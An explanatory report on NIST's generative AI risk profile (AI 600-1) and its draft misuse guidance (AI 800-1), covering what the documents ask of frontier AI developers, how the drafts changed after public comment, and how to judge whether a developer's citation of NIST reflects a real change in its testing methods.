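# Citations of NIST AI 600-1 and AI 800-1 in developer frameworks, system cards and evaluator reports

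## What do NIST AI 600-1 and AI 800-1 ask developers to do?

NIST AI 600-1 and NIST AI 800-1 are voluntary guidance on the risks of advanced AI from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Department of Commerce agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. AI 600-1 is a risk profile for generative AI, published in final form in July 2024. AI 800-1 covers the deliberate misuse of powerful models to cause harm, and NIST has issued it only as public drafts, in July 2024 and January 2025. Companies that build the most capable models, and organisations that test those models, refer to NIST's work in their publications. Such a reference may mean that the guidance shaped what a company does, or that the company described an existing practice in NIST's terms. Readers need to know what the guidance contains to tell which.

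The references appear in safety frameworks, system cards and evaluator reports. A safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. A system card, which some developers call a model card, accompanies one model and describes its tests, results and safeguards. An evaluator report comes from a public or private organisation outside the developer that tests models or reviews the developer's own tests.

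### The AI RMF and its four functions

Both documents build on the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which is older and more general. NIST released it for voluntary use on 26 January 2023, according to the agency's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. It is meant for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI, in any sector.

The core of the AI RMF has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Govern covers an organisation's policies, roles and accountability. Map means working out the context in which a system operates and the risks that arise there, measure means assessing those risks, and manage means prioritising and acting on them. NIST says that govern applies to every stage of risk management, while an organisation can apply the other three to a specific system at a specific stage. Each function is divided into categories, and each category into numbered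 subcategories that briefly describe a desired outcome. The outcome in Govern 1.3, for example, is that an organisation has processes for deciding how much risk management it needs, given its risk tolerance.

### The Profile: 12 risks and a code for each action

In NIST's usage a profile applies the AI RMF to one setting or technology. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), with the subtitle *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, does so for generative AI, and "the Profile" below always means this document, AI 600-1. It opens with 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

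- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) information or capabilities
- confabulation, meaning false content that a model presents with confidence
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias or homogenization
- human-AI configuration, which includes over-reliance and emotional entanglement
- information integrity, which includes disinformation
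- information security, which includes help with cyberattacks
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration, such as poorly vetted third-party data

Much of this list concerns ordinary commercial products. The CBRN and information security entries matter most for severe risks from frontier models. The list has no entry for models escaping human control, because NIST confined the Profile to risks with an existing evidence base and set aside speculative ones from future systems.

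The rest of the document is mostly tables of suggested actions. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* counts more than 200. NIST groups the actions under AI RMF subcategories, gives each a code, and tags each with the risks it addresses.

NIST defines CBRN risk as easier access to harmful information or design capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In its fuller description, NIST wrote that, as of mid-2024, studies had found that language models gave would-be attackers little help beyond a search engine, and making or using a chemical or biological agent still took expertise, materials and infrastructure. (The models in those studies are now several generations old.) NIST nonetheless advised monitoring whether AI tools can help plan the use of CBRN weapons, and whether generative systems have access to relevant data and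 tools.

In action GV-1.3-003, NIST AI 600-1 suggests that organisations write a test plan and a response policy "before developing highly capable models", to evaluate periodically whether the model poses CBRN or offensive cyber risks. GV stands for govern, 1.3 is the subcategory on risk tolerance, and 003 marks the third action in that subcategory. The action table gives this action a CBRN tag and assigns the subcategory to people with governance and oversight tasks.

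A developer that cites GV-1.3-003 is therefore citing a single sentence, which calls for a plan to be in place before the model is developed. It doesn't specify which tests to run, how often to run them, what result should trigger the response, or what the response should be. Other actions tagged CBRN are about as general. GV-1.2-002 calls for policies on internal and external evaluation, before and after deployment. GV-1.3-002 calls for minimum thresholds in deployment decisions but doesn't set any, and GV-1.3-007 calls for a plan to halt a system that poses "unacceptable negative risk", which each organisation has to define. NIST also notes that not every action suits every organisation. The tables cover only some of the AI RMF's subcategories, because the public working group behind the Profile focused on governance, content provenance, testing before deployment, and incident disclosure.

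### The misuse draft: seven objectives

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second draft of AI 800-1, is narrower and far more detailed. It comes from the US AI Safety Institute, the part of NIST that became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later that year. A dual-use foundation model is, roughly, a large general-purpose model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public safety, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The draft covers only deliberate misuse, such as weapons development, cyberattacks and sexual abuse imagery, and excludes accidents.

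AI 800-1 sets out seven objectives and 20 practices for reaching them. Each practice comes with recommendations on how to carry it out and a list of documentation that could show whether the developer followed it. A developer may reach an objective by other means, in which case NIST suggests keeping similarly detailed records and explaining why the alternative works at least as well.

**Objective 1: identify potential misuse risk.** Before training, developers forecast a planned model's capabilities by studying "proxy models", which are already deployed and have similar capabilities. They then write threat profiles, each naming a malicious actor, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, the places in that chain where the model would help, and the harm itself. One capability can require several profiles, because automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, for example, poses different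 risks when used by a criminal group than when used by a state. For each profile, the developer estimates likelihood and impact. The developer documents the proxy models, the list of profiles and why its coverage is adequate, the assessment of each profile, and, where possible, how past predictions compared with what happened.

The measure of risk throughout is marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools make possible. NIST gives no formula, but if an attacker succeeds in one attempt out of 1,000 with today's tools and three out of 1,000 with the new model, the marginal risk would be the difference, two in 1,000, multiplied by the harm of a success. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the announcement of the second draft, presents the emphasis on marginal risk as one of the draft's main updates.

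NIST's baseline for measuring added risk includes AI models already available to attackers, so a second model as dangerous as the one in the example would add almost no risk if it came out a month later. A series of releases can therefore raise the total risk while each developer after the first truthfully reports a small increase. Updating estimates as the wider ecosystem changes, as NIST recommends, does not solve this problem because the update moves the baseline too.

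**Objective 2 is to plan how to manage misuse risk.** NIST asks developers to match each anticipated capability to safeguards and draw up a plan with resources and timelines. It also asks them to record their criteria for choosing safeguards and the concrete steps they will take if later measurements show that the safeguards fall short. NIST lets each organisation decide what level of risk is acceptable.

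**Objective 3: protect the model from unauthorized access, if necessary.** This objective concerns theft, especially of the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model. NIST recommends that developers assess who might try to steal the model, including insiders, and apply security in proportion to the threat. They should also document evidence from penetration tests and similar exercises, and summarise their security measures, ideally with the standards they used. The strictest recommendation applies where safety relies on keeping a model confidential. Developers should then develop the model only once the risk of theft is sufficiently low, and adjust or halt the work if that risk rises.

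**Objective 4: measure misuse risk.** Most of the draft's technical content on testing belongs here, and it has two parts, capability evaluations and red-teaming of safeguards. (Red-teaming means having people attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.)

Capability evaluations measure how well a model performs tasks relevant to a threat profile. NIST suggests starting with automated tests that take few resources to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, then using more precise, resource-intensive tests if the results are worrying or unclear. A low score is weak evidence if the testers did not try hard, so NIST recommends maximising the model's performance through better prompts, supporting software and further training, which researchers call capability elicitation. If an attacker could put in more effort than the testers did, NIST asks developers to account for that gap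 when they interpret the results. It also asks them to keep test questions out of the training data and measure any overlap that remains.

Red teams then try to get past the safeguards. Because a red team can't be allowed to build a real weapon, it may attempt a harmless proxy task instead, which NIST says must be at least as easy as the real harm. If a capable team fails at an easier task, that is evidence that the real harm is out of reach too, but failure at a harder task shows very little. The comparison has to cover both the task's inherent difficulty and any difficulty the safeguards add. For each exercise, the developer records the goal, the team's composition and expertise, and its resources, access and time. For capability tests, the developer also describes the method "in enough detail to reproduce it".

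**Objective 5: mitigate misuse risk before deployments.** NIST asks developers to put safeguards in place with evidence that they work, estimate the remaining risk, and choose a form of release that fits that risk. Developers who cannot manage the risk adequately should consider changing or delaying the release. NIST also suggests a margin of safety between estimated and actual risk, because attackers keep learning after release. The margin should be larger for more severe or less certain risks. Developers should document their safeguards, the evidence for them, the level of access in each deployment, and their basis for judging the risk acceptable.

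**Objective 6** asks developers to monitor and respond to misuse. It has five practices, more than any other objective: watching for misuse, responding to incidents, setting up channels for reports, protecting outside researchers from legal action, and paying bounties for model flaws. The documentation includes a vulnerability disclosure policy, a safe harbour policy for researchers who act in good faith, and the terms of the bounty programme.

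**Objective 7** is for developers to disclose their misuse risk management practices. This involves publishing transparency reports and updating them regularly, for instance with each major version of a model. It also involves sharing more detailed information with other companies in the supply chain, as appropriate, and reporting verified incidents of misuse, for example to incident databases.

### What an outsider could check

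None of the 20 practices sets a numerical threshold. An outsider can still check several of them, because they specify a document, a sequence of steps or a comparison. Others use words like "adequate" and "commensurate", which leave the developer to judge whether it has met them.

| Practice in the second misuse draft | What an outsider could check | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 Threat profiles | Whether a list existed before training, with actors, tasks and harms | Whether its coverage is adequate |
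| 3.2 Security | Which standards the developer names | What is commensurate with the risk |
| 4.1 Capability evaluations | Whether another team could repeat the test; whether the developer measured overlap with training data | How much elicitation is enough |
| 4.2 Red-teaming | The team's expertise, access and time; the proxy task and the case for its being easier | How closely the team resembles a real attacker |
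| 5.3 Deployment decision | Whether the developer states a basis for it | Its risk tolerance and the size of any margin of safety |
| 6.4 Safe harbour | Whether both policies are public | Which researchers get extra access |
| 7.1 Transparency report | Whether one appears with each major version | How much detail is safe to publish |

Outsiders can see much of what the second column lists only if the developer publishes it. NIST offers the documentation lists for internal records as well as for sharing, so a developer could follow Practice 1.2 fully without publishing anything. The absence of a citation or list is therefore weak evidence that a developer doesn't follow a practice.

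An outsider can learn less about what a developer did from a citation of the Profile than from a citation of AI 800-1. The Profile's codes make it easy to cite exactly, but the action behind a code is usually a single general sentence. A safety framework could correctly cite GV-1.3-007 if it included any plan at all for halting a system, whereas a developer that claims to have used a proxy task in line with Practice 4.2 of AI 800-1 commits itself to much more.

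### Where the two documents stand now

NIST wrote both documents to carry out Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, five days after the second draft of AI 800-1 came out, but the revocation did not in itself cancel either document.

In mid-2026 NIST still listed the Profile on the AI RMF page, under a notice that the AI RMF 1.0 "is being revised". The revision follows from the White House AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, which, by NIST's summary, directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. NIST's topic page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), still linked to the framework after an update on 30 September 2026.

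So far the order has not changed the Profile's text. NIST's summary mentions only the AI RMF, but a matching edit of the Profile would probably affect the entries on information integrity and harmful bias, and perhaps the one on environmental impacts. The CBRN and information security entries have little to do with the order's subjects. The action codes may be a more practical problem, because each contains the number of an AI RMF subcategory. If the revision renumbers the subcategories, older citations of actions such as GV-1.3-003 will no longer match the framework.

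NIST appears never to have finished AI 800-1. It took comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025, and no final version is on record. On 2 March 2026 NIST still listed both drafts as current, which suggests that it had not formally withdrawn the text. The listing is weak evidence that work continues, though, because the list also includes drafts from as far back as 2019 and still has the first draft of AI 800-1, which the second superseded.

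CAISI has meanwhile moved on to narrower guidance about testing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of AI 800-2 in January 2026 and promised guidelines for other types of evaluation. On 24 November 2026 came NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which opened comments on a first draft of SP 2400-801 until 22 February. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the term NIST now uses for AI, and uplift is the extra help a model gives to someone attempting a task.)

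The number may reflect a connection with AI 800-1. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning used to be numbered AI 100-2, and NIST (2026) released the latest draft of it as SP 2400-102. By the same pattern, AI 800-1 would become SP 2400-801. But the numbering is weak evidence that AI 800-1 is being replaced, and evaluating uplift corresponds to Objectives 1 and 4 of that draft, with no obvious place for weight security, incident response or safe harbours. On this evidence, a developer that cites AI 800-1 in 2026 is citing a draft that NIST never finalised, though another document may replace part of it.

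### NIST's security standards are a different matter

NIST published computer security guidance in its Special Publication (SP) 800 series long before it wrote about AI. Three publications in the series are easy to confuse with AI 800-1. SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems. SP 800-171 covers sensitive but unclassified government information on systems outside the federal government, and NIST (2021) describes SP 800-172 as its supplement. SP 800-218 is the Secure Software Development Framework. These publications can help a company protect a model's weights from intruders, but they don't include a method for testing whether the model would help a user make a pathogen.

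In Objective 3 of the AI 800-1 draft, NIST lists SP 800-53 and the Secure Software Development Framework as examples of good cybersecurity practice. A developer that protects its model weights with SP 800-53 controls is doing something the draft recommends, though it may well have done so for years without reading the draft. A citation of SP 800-53 is therefore evidence about a developer's security practice, but not about whether it used AI 800-1.

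The names of NIST documents are as easy to confuse as their numbers. "NIST RMF" can mean either the AI RMF or NIST's older Risk Management Framework for the security of information systems. NIST is also preparing a Cyber AI Profile, which is separate from the generative AI profile, and a set of SP 800-53 overlays for securing AI systems. The prefix "SP" no longer distinguishes security standards from AI guidance, now that the SP 2400 series covers AI. Anyone counting citations therefore has to check the full designation and title.

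| Designation | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI 100-1 (AI RMF) | Managing AI risk in general | Final, January 2023; under revision |
| AI 600-1 (the Profile) | 12 risks of generative AI | Final, July 2024 |
| AI 800-1 (the misuse drafts) | Deliberate misuse of powerful models | Drafts, July 2024 and January 2025 |
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests | First draft, January 2026 |
| SP 2400-801 | Evaluating uplift | First draft, November 2026 |
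| SP 800-53 | Security and privacy controls | Established security standard |
| SP 800-171 | Sensitive government information on outside systems | Established security standard |
| SP 800-218 | Secure software development | Established security standard |

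## How much of the guidance came from what developers already did?

Much of AI 800-1 appears to describe what developers already did, at least in outline. NIST's January 2025 revision also moved the text closer to developers' own policies on thresholds and softened several of its more demanding requests. If NIST built the guidance from existing practice, a developer could match it without changing anything, and similar wording in a safety framework would not be a sign of NIST's influence.

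### What developers had published by July 2024

NIST released the first draft of AI 800-1 on 26 July 2024, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). By then, Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), OpenAI its Preparedness Framework (2023) and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework (2024). In May 2024, leading AI companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and another 13 developers had signalled by doing so that they would publish similar frameworks by February 2025.

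That count comes from *Comments on the Initial Public Draft of NIST AI 800-1* by Schuett, Williams, Buhl and colleagues (2024) at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford. They also describe capability thresholds, the method at the core of the three published policies. A developer decides in advance what level of a dangerous capability would require extra safeguards, then tests the model against that level. It goes ahead only if the model falls short of the level or adequate safeguards are in place. According to Schuett and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already used this method for major development and deployment decisions.

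NIST's endnotes to the first draft give a second view of the overlap, because they name the earlier work behind many of the practices.

| Practice | Earlier work | Date | Who makes the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing threat profiles | Policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the start-up Magic | 2023–2024 | NIST |
| Capability thresholds | Policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 2023–2024 | Schuett and colleagues |
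| Monitoring for misuse | Statements by Meta, Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Amazon, Inflection and OpenAI | Several for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit | NIST |
| Publishing results of tests before release | OpenAI's GPT-4 system card; Anthropic's addendum for Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2023; 2024 | NIST |
| Protecting model weights | A RAND report on securing weights | 2024 | NIST |
| Staged release | A research paper on methods of release | 2023 | NIST |
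| Allowing for better elicitation after release | Research, including work by the evaluator METR | From 2023 | NIST |

For the last three practices, NIST cites researchers and no developer, but developers may still have been following these practices. NIST cites the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies only as examples of threat profiles, although all three also contained capability thresholds. The guidance therefore probably overlapped with developers' existing practice more than the endnotes show. The Seoul commitments do not appear in the first draft's endnotes.

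Schuett and colleagues wrote that some developers may have already adopted many of the practices while others had not. By contrast, the trade association SIIA (2024), which represents nearly 400 companies in the information business, told NIST that technical guidance and formal standards for reaching the seven objectives did not yet exist, and that efforts to understand and reduce misuse risk were "in their infancy".

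These two accounts are compatible. A developer could have had a red team and a list of threats in 2023 without an agreed way to judge whether the red team was good enough or the list complete. The guidance could therefore be broadly familiar to developers but still add new details, so the details are the better place to look for its influence.

The best evidence of overlap would be a developer's statement to NIST that it already followed a practice. The Frontier Model Forum (2024), an industry-supported non-profit that works on safety practices for frontier AI, commended the draft in a letter of 9 September, but its praise doesn't show whether developers already did what NIST recommended. The AI Alliance, a coalition that favours open models, asked NIST to build on existing frameworks, including the Forum's best practices for safety evaluations. If NIST had followed that request closely,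 the guidance would have resembled industry practice even more.

### What changed between the two drafts

The first draft of AI 800-1 ends on page 22 and the second on page 64. The seven objectives stayed in the same order, and the number of practices fell from 21 to 20 because NIST merged two on model theft. Most of the added length is in three appendices, which cover measurement, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse. NIST said the revision drew on comments from more than 70 experts in industry, academia and civil society.

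The appendix on measurement sorts evaluations by setting, by grading method, by how much the model does on its own, and by how closely the task resembles real misuse. The chemical and biological appendix covers methods in more detail: automated question sets, tests of how well a model helps with specific tasks, expert assessment, and uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without the model.

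For uplift studies, NIST recommends recruiting enough participants to rule out a worrying effect and looking at the best performers as well as the average, since a few highly successful participants may represent a serious risk. It also allows developers to use cheaper tests to compare a new model with one already studied. For example, if laboratory studies have shown how much an existing model helps with making a virus, a developer might conclude that a new model's risk is manageable because it scores much lower on questions about laboratory work.

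The cyber appendix includes a worked estimate of marginal risk. Suppose a model automates a task that takes up 20% of the time an attacker spends on each operation. Each operation then takes 0.8 of the original time, so the number of attacks can rise to 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times the baseline. If harm rises in proportion, the marginal risk is a quarter of the baseline harm. NIST warns that the figure could be lower if the additional targets are harder to break into, or higher if cheaper attacks attract more attackers.

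Developers influenced this new detail too. The recent uplift studies NIST cites include one on biological threats that OpenAI published in 2024. NIST also cites Google's Project Naptime on the use of tools in cyber tests, and elsewhere draws on tests that the US and UK AI safety institutes ran on Anthropic and OpenAI models. A developer that reported an uplift study in 2025 may therefore have used a method that OpenAI had published before NIST recommended it.

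In July 2024, under Practice 2.1, NIST asked developers to define a risk threshold for each threat profile and document the level of risk they considered unacceptable. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. Schuett and colleagues objected that estimates of such risks were too unreliable for deciding whether to deploy a model. They proposed using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, which developers can test more reliably.

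In January 2025 NIST stopped asking developers to write down an unacceptable level of risk for each threat. It asked them instead to match each anticipated capability to the safeguards it would require. This is close to what the GovAI researchers call a capability threshold, although NIST does not ask for a fixed level at which the safeguards become necessary. The change probably made compliance easier for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose policies already linked capabilities to safeguards. It also removed the requirement for written risk levels, which outsiders could have looked for.

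In the July draft, NIST already asked developers to compare the help a model gives an attacker with the help available from other tools. In January it stated at the outset that the whole document applies to this added, or marginal, risk. It also gave more flexibility to developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. It noted that implementation may vary with a developer's size and resources, and suggested offering a model through a company-controlled interface to learn about its effects before releasing the weights.

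A new section on the supply chain has advice for eight groups besides the original developer, including cloud providers, app stores, outside evaluators and government agencies.

Several changes made the guidance less demanding:

- In July NIST told developers to rely on outside red teams that were "meaningfully independent from the model developer". In January independence became one of several factors to consider.
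- In July it asked developers to share information about their risk management with independent recipients who could disclose deficiencies publicly. In January NIST asked them to share it with other developers and companies in the supply chain, as appropriate.
- The July draft lists cancelling a deployment among the options when risk is too high. The January draft lists only changing or delaying it.
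- As a last resort, the July draft suggests that a developer might "not develop the model at all". The January draft suggests delaying development.

Some of the revisions asked more of developers. In July NIST wanted them to test systems that were "reasonably optimized" for the task, but in January it asked them to maximise performance. The January version also asked for tests throughout development, and for transparency reports to include plans for future safety and security improvements.

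The January draft also stops citing the four developer policies as examples of threat profiles and the six companies' statements on monitoring. It does cite Anthropic's updated policy, for a point about forecasting how much a model might improve after release with better tools. It also cites the Seoul commitments in a new recommendation that developers consider aligning their transparency reports with safety promises they have already made. A company that has kept those promises could follow this recommendation with little or no change.

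### Which comments NIST acted on

Groups with quite different aims commented on the first draft. Besides SIIA, the AI Alliance and the GovAI researchers, they included two think tanks. The Center for Data Innovation, in *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), asked NIST to pay attention to systems of several AI agents, where misuse can spread from one agent to the next. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) asked NIST to reorder the objectives to follow a model's life from before training to after an incident.

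| Request | Who asked | What NIST did in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Use a marginal risk standard | SIIA | Adopted it for the whole document |
| Cover the wider supply chain | SIIA, AI Alliance, Schuett and colleagues | Added a section |
| Make the guidance workable for open models | SIIA, AI Alliance | Added flexibility and advice on release |
| Recommend capability thresholds | Schuett and colleagues | Matched capabilities to safeguards, without fixed levels |
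| Recommend safety frameworks and safety cases | Schuett and colleagues | Added neither as a practice |
| Label some practices "aspirational" | SIIA | Added a footnote on the limits of the science |
| Address AI agents in monitoring, or systems of several agents | Schuett and colleagues, Center for Data Innovation | Left agents out of the monitoring practice |
| Arrange the objectives by lifecycle | IAPS | Kept the order and added a diagram of the lifecycle |

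A safety case (fifth row) is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Schuett and colleagues wanted one from developers of the most capable models, and suggested defining those as models trained with more than 10^26 operations. NIST did not adopt that threshold, but it did ask developers to explain why their planned safeguards are adequate, which would be one part of a safety case.

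Commenters disagreed about open models. SIIA warned that developers of open models would find it hard, if not impossible, to meet the objective on managing risk before deployment. Schuett and colleagues also saw benefits in open models, but wanted developers to assess their risks more extensively and not to release the weights of any model more capable than all existing ones. NIST's revision was closer to SIIA's position.

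SIIA asked for the labels because lawmakers had begun to write NIST guidance into law, as in Colorado, and it feared that a voluntary practice could become a requirement before anyone knew how to carry it out. It wanted NIST to mark a practice as aspirational wherever technical guidance was missing. The July draft had defined every objective as an "aspirational outcome", but in January NIST changed this to "target outcome". NIST still met part of SIIA's request by acknowledging in a new footnote that some objectives may be hard to achieve fully with current science. It also added "voluntary" to the document's opening sentence.

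The AI Alliance later announced that NIST had "adopted many of our recommendations", without saying which. The claim is plausible, since NIST did expand its advice on open models and the supply chain. But SIIA had asked for both changes, and the GovAI researchers had asked for more on the supply chain, so the Alliance's letter may have made little difference by itself. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) likewise welcomed changes in line with its earlier feedback. When several groups make the same request, readers can't tell from the text whose letter persuaded NIST, or whether NIST had already planned the change.

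Some influence may also have come through meetings rather than letters. SIIA urged NIST to work with Task Force 5.1 of the AI Safety Institute's consortium before finishing the document. Schuett, lead author on the GovAI comments, belonged to that task force and had earlier worked on Google DeepMind's public policy team.

The civil liberties group CDT (2025) and the security think tank IST (2025) commented on the second draft. No third draft or final version is on record, so their letters have not affected any text that a developer could cite.

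### Requests that may have been new to developers

If a developer began to do something only after NIST asked for it, and no developer had published it before, NIST's influence would be a reasonable explanation. The best candidates are detailed requests for which NIST cites no developer's policy:

- **Forecasts written before training (July 2024).** NIST suggests documenting what a developer expected a model to be able to do, along with later measurements of what it could do.
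- **Red-team results at several levels of access (July 2024).** These would show the least access an attacker needs, from ordinary use through an interface to possession of the weights.
- **A safe harbour policy for outside researchers (July 2024).** NIST cites a research proposal for this.
- **Misuse reports in a common, machine-readable format (July 2024).** NIST cites research on incident databases.
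- **A comparison of past risk predictions with what happened (January 2025).** NIST added this in the second draft.

A missing citation doesn't prove that a request was new, as the capability thresholds show. Each request that might be new needs checking against what developers had published before the draft that introduced it. The last item first appeared in the January 2025 draft, so a developer that published such a comparison in late 2024 could not have taken the idea from the first draft.

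Some candidates would also be stronger evidence of NIST's influence than others. A safe harbour policy would be fairly weak evidence, because researchers had proposed one before NIST did, and a developer might have been responding to them. A forecast written before training would be stronger, because a developer can't write one for a model it has already trained, whereas it can relabel an old red-team exercise in NIST's terms. If developers began publishing forecasts after July 2024, with later measurements beside them and a citation of AI 800-1, existing practice would be a poor explanation.

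## What would show that a citation reflects a changed method?

A reader judging whether NIST's guidance changed a method has to look at what the developer cites the guidance for, and then at dates, earlier versions, costs and other possible causes.

In a constructed example, a developer runs an uplift study of the kind NIST describes in the second draft of AI 800-1, to measure how much its model would help a novice with dangerous biology. It recruits people with no laboratory training and asks them to plan how to grow a harmless virus, as a stand-in for a dangerous one. Half of them may use only the web, and the other half may also use the model. Experts grade the plans, and the developer publishes the difference in grades between the groups.

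### Six kinds of citation

The developer could refer to NIST in its report on the study in at least six ways. The table starts with the one that gives a reader the least to check.

| Kind of citation | What the developer might write | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Name-only | "See also NIST AI 800-1" | The developer knows the document exists |
| General claim of alignment | "Our biology testing aligns with NIST guidance" | The developer wants readers to connect the two |
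| Borrowed vocabulary | "We measured marginal risk for this threat profile" | The developer uses terms that NIST also uses |
| Crosswalk entry | "Objective 4: see our uplift study" | Which NIST item the developer thinks the study satisfies |
| Method-specific | "We report the best performers as well as the average, as the appendix on biological misuse recommends" | A particular practice to compare with a particular recommendation |
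| Attributed change | "We reported only averages until the January 2025 draft persuaded us to add the best performers" | What changed, when, and the developer's account of why |

General claims of alignment are easy to collect. NIST writes that the success of the AI RMF "depends upon its widespread use", and it publishes organisations' supportive statements on its website.

Shared vocabulary is weak evidence of a changed method because terms pass from industry to NIST as well as from NIST to industry. SIIA, for instance, asked NIST for a marginal risk standard before NIST applied one to the whole of AI 800-1. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) argues that NIST matters to frontier AI governance mainly because it standardises the terms organisations use to document and communicate risk. If so, many organisations could adopt NIST's terms without changing their tests.

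A crosswalk is a table that matches the items of one framework to those of another. Each entry points to an exact place in the NIST document but usually leaves out when the developer adopted the practice. Crosswalks are therefore well suited to retroactive mapping, in which a developer assigns an existing practice to a NIST category without changing the practice.

An attributed change is the best evidence of the six, but it still relies on the developer's own account. Companies have reasons to credit a government agency they want to please.

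### Five tests of influence

Behind all five tests is one question: would the developer probably have done the same thing if NIST had never issued the guidance?

- **Date.** Is the practice newer than the guidance? If the developer published it earlier, NIST can't have prompted it, though NIST may have helped to keep it going.
- **Specificity.** Did the recommendation come from NIST in particular? Many groups recommend red-teaming, so a new red team could have many origins. An unusual detail or combination of details narrows the field.
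- **Earlier version.** Did the developer's previous framework, report or protocol lack the practice? An addition to the text can still describe an old habit that nobody had written down, so an earlier test protocol is better evidence than an earlier policy.
- **Other causes.** Does the author credit a law, a public commitment, another standard or an incident? If so, NIST may have contributed little. If the author gives no reason, the question stays open.
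- **Cost.** Did the developer spend money, lose time or give up an option it wanted? A company can add a label for almost nothing, so a label alone needs little explanation. An expensive change needs more.

The date test comes closest to ruling influence out. The other tests only make influence seem more or less likely, and a practice can fail one of them and still have been influenced by NIST. For example, a safe harbour policy for researchers may take very little effort to write and still be a real change.

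### The same study, changed or relabelled

Suppose the developer first ran its study in spring 2024, before either draft of AI 800-1 came out. It had 20 people in each group and published only the average scores. In 2026 it runs a second study on a new model and cites the January 2025 draft.

Suppose the developer changes its study to follow NIST's advice on how many participants to recruit. Using the web alone, 10% of novices write a workable plan, and the developer would worry if the model raised this to 25%. A study with 20 people in each group would usually miss a rise of that size. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting it at the conventional 5% significance level, the developer needs about 100 people in each group, so it recruits 200 people instead of 40. It also reports how the best performers did, and publishes the result alongside the forecast it wrote before training.

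In the other version, the developer repeats the 2024 design and adds a sentence: "This study implements Objective 4 of NIST AI 800-1." That is defensible because an uplift study measures misuse risk. But the study would have been the same without NIST's guidance, and its groups are still too small to rule out the rise that would worry the developer.

| Test | What the developer would publish to pass | What the relabelled study offers |
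|---|---|---|
| Date | A protocol dated after January 2025 that contains the new elements | The 2024 design again |
| Specificity | The group size, the best-performer analysis and the forecast, each tied to a recommendation | A reference to a whole objective |
| Earlier version | The 2024 protocol, so that readers can compare | No protocol, or two that match |
| Other causes | Why the team changed the design, including any law or outside adviser that played a part | No explanation |
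| Cost | The 160 extra participants and any delay to the release | One added sentence |

Even the changed study leaves some doubt about whether NIST's guidance prompted the changes. Medical researchers routinely calculate how many participants a trial needs, so any statistician might have told the developer to enlarge the groups. Someone worried about rare, highly capable attackers might have thought of looking at the best performers. The developer is less likely to have independently made both changes and added a forecast soon after NIST recommended all three.

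Relabelling an existing method can also produce a method-specific citation. The 2024 study compared people using the model with people using only the web. The developer could therefore truthfully cite NIST's advice on marginal risk for a comparison it had chosen before the advice existed. A reader would need the date of the original protocol to see that the comparison came first.

NIST's influence could also make testing less demanding. A developer that used to run an uplift study for every model could cite the January 2025 draft's advice on cheaper tests and switch to automated questions. That would be a real change of method, and possibly a sensible one, but the savings would explain it about as well as NIST's advice would.

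### Why a company might cite NIST and change nothing

Sociologists have a well-developed account of how organisations adopt official language without changing their work. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt policies, departments and procedures partly because outsiders expect them, whether or not these improve the work. Having them makes an organisation look responsible and harder to accuse of negligence. One of their examples is the no-smoking sign, which offers this protection even if nobody enforces it.

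General rules often fit particular tasks badly, so strict conformity can get in the way of the work. Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations cope by "decoupling", which means keeping the formal structure for show while daily activity follows practical needs. The theory applies best where outsiders struggle to judge the results, as with schools. It fits AI developers in part, because a customer can tell whether a model writes good code but not whether its safeguards would stop someone trying to make a pathogen.

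The theory predicts that organisations in one industry will look alike on paper, differ in practice, and try to keep inspection to a minimum. If NIST citations are mostly symbolic, developers that cite the same recommendation should run quite different tests and publish little that would let anyone compare them. Meyer and Rowan also expected powerful organisations to build their own procedures into the rules. The overlap between AI 800-1 and developers' earlier policies is consistent with that, but equally consistent with NIST having asked experienced people what worked.

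None of this requires dishonesty. Meyer and Rowan thought staff who believe in the official structure often work harder to make things run well, and they took no position on whether decoupled organisations are less effective overall.

*The endogeneity of legal regulation* (1999), a later study of US employment law, traces the process into the courts through the example of employee grievance procedures. Professionals promoted these procedures as a way to comply with anti-discrimination law, and employers adopted them to cut costs and signal compliance. Courts then began to treat them as part of what fairness required, which gave legal value to practices that had begun as gestures.

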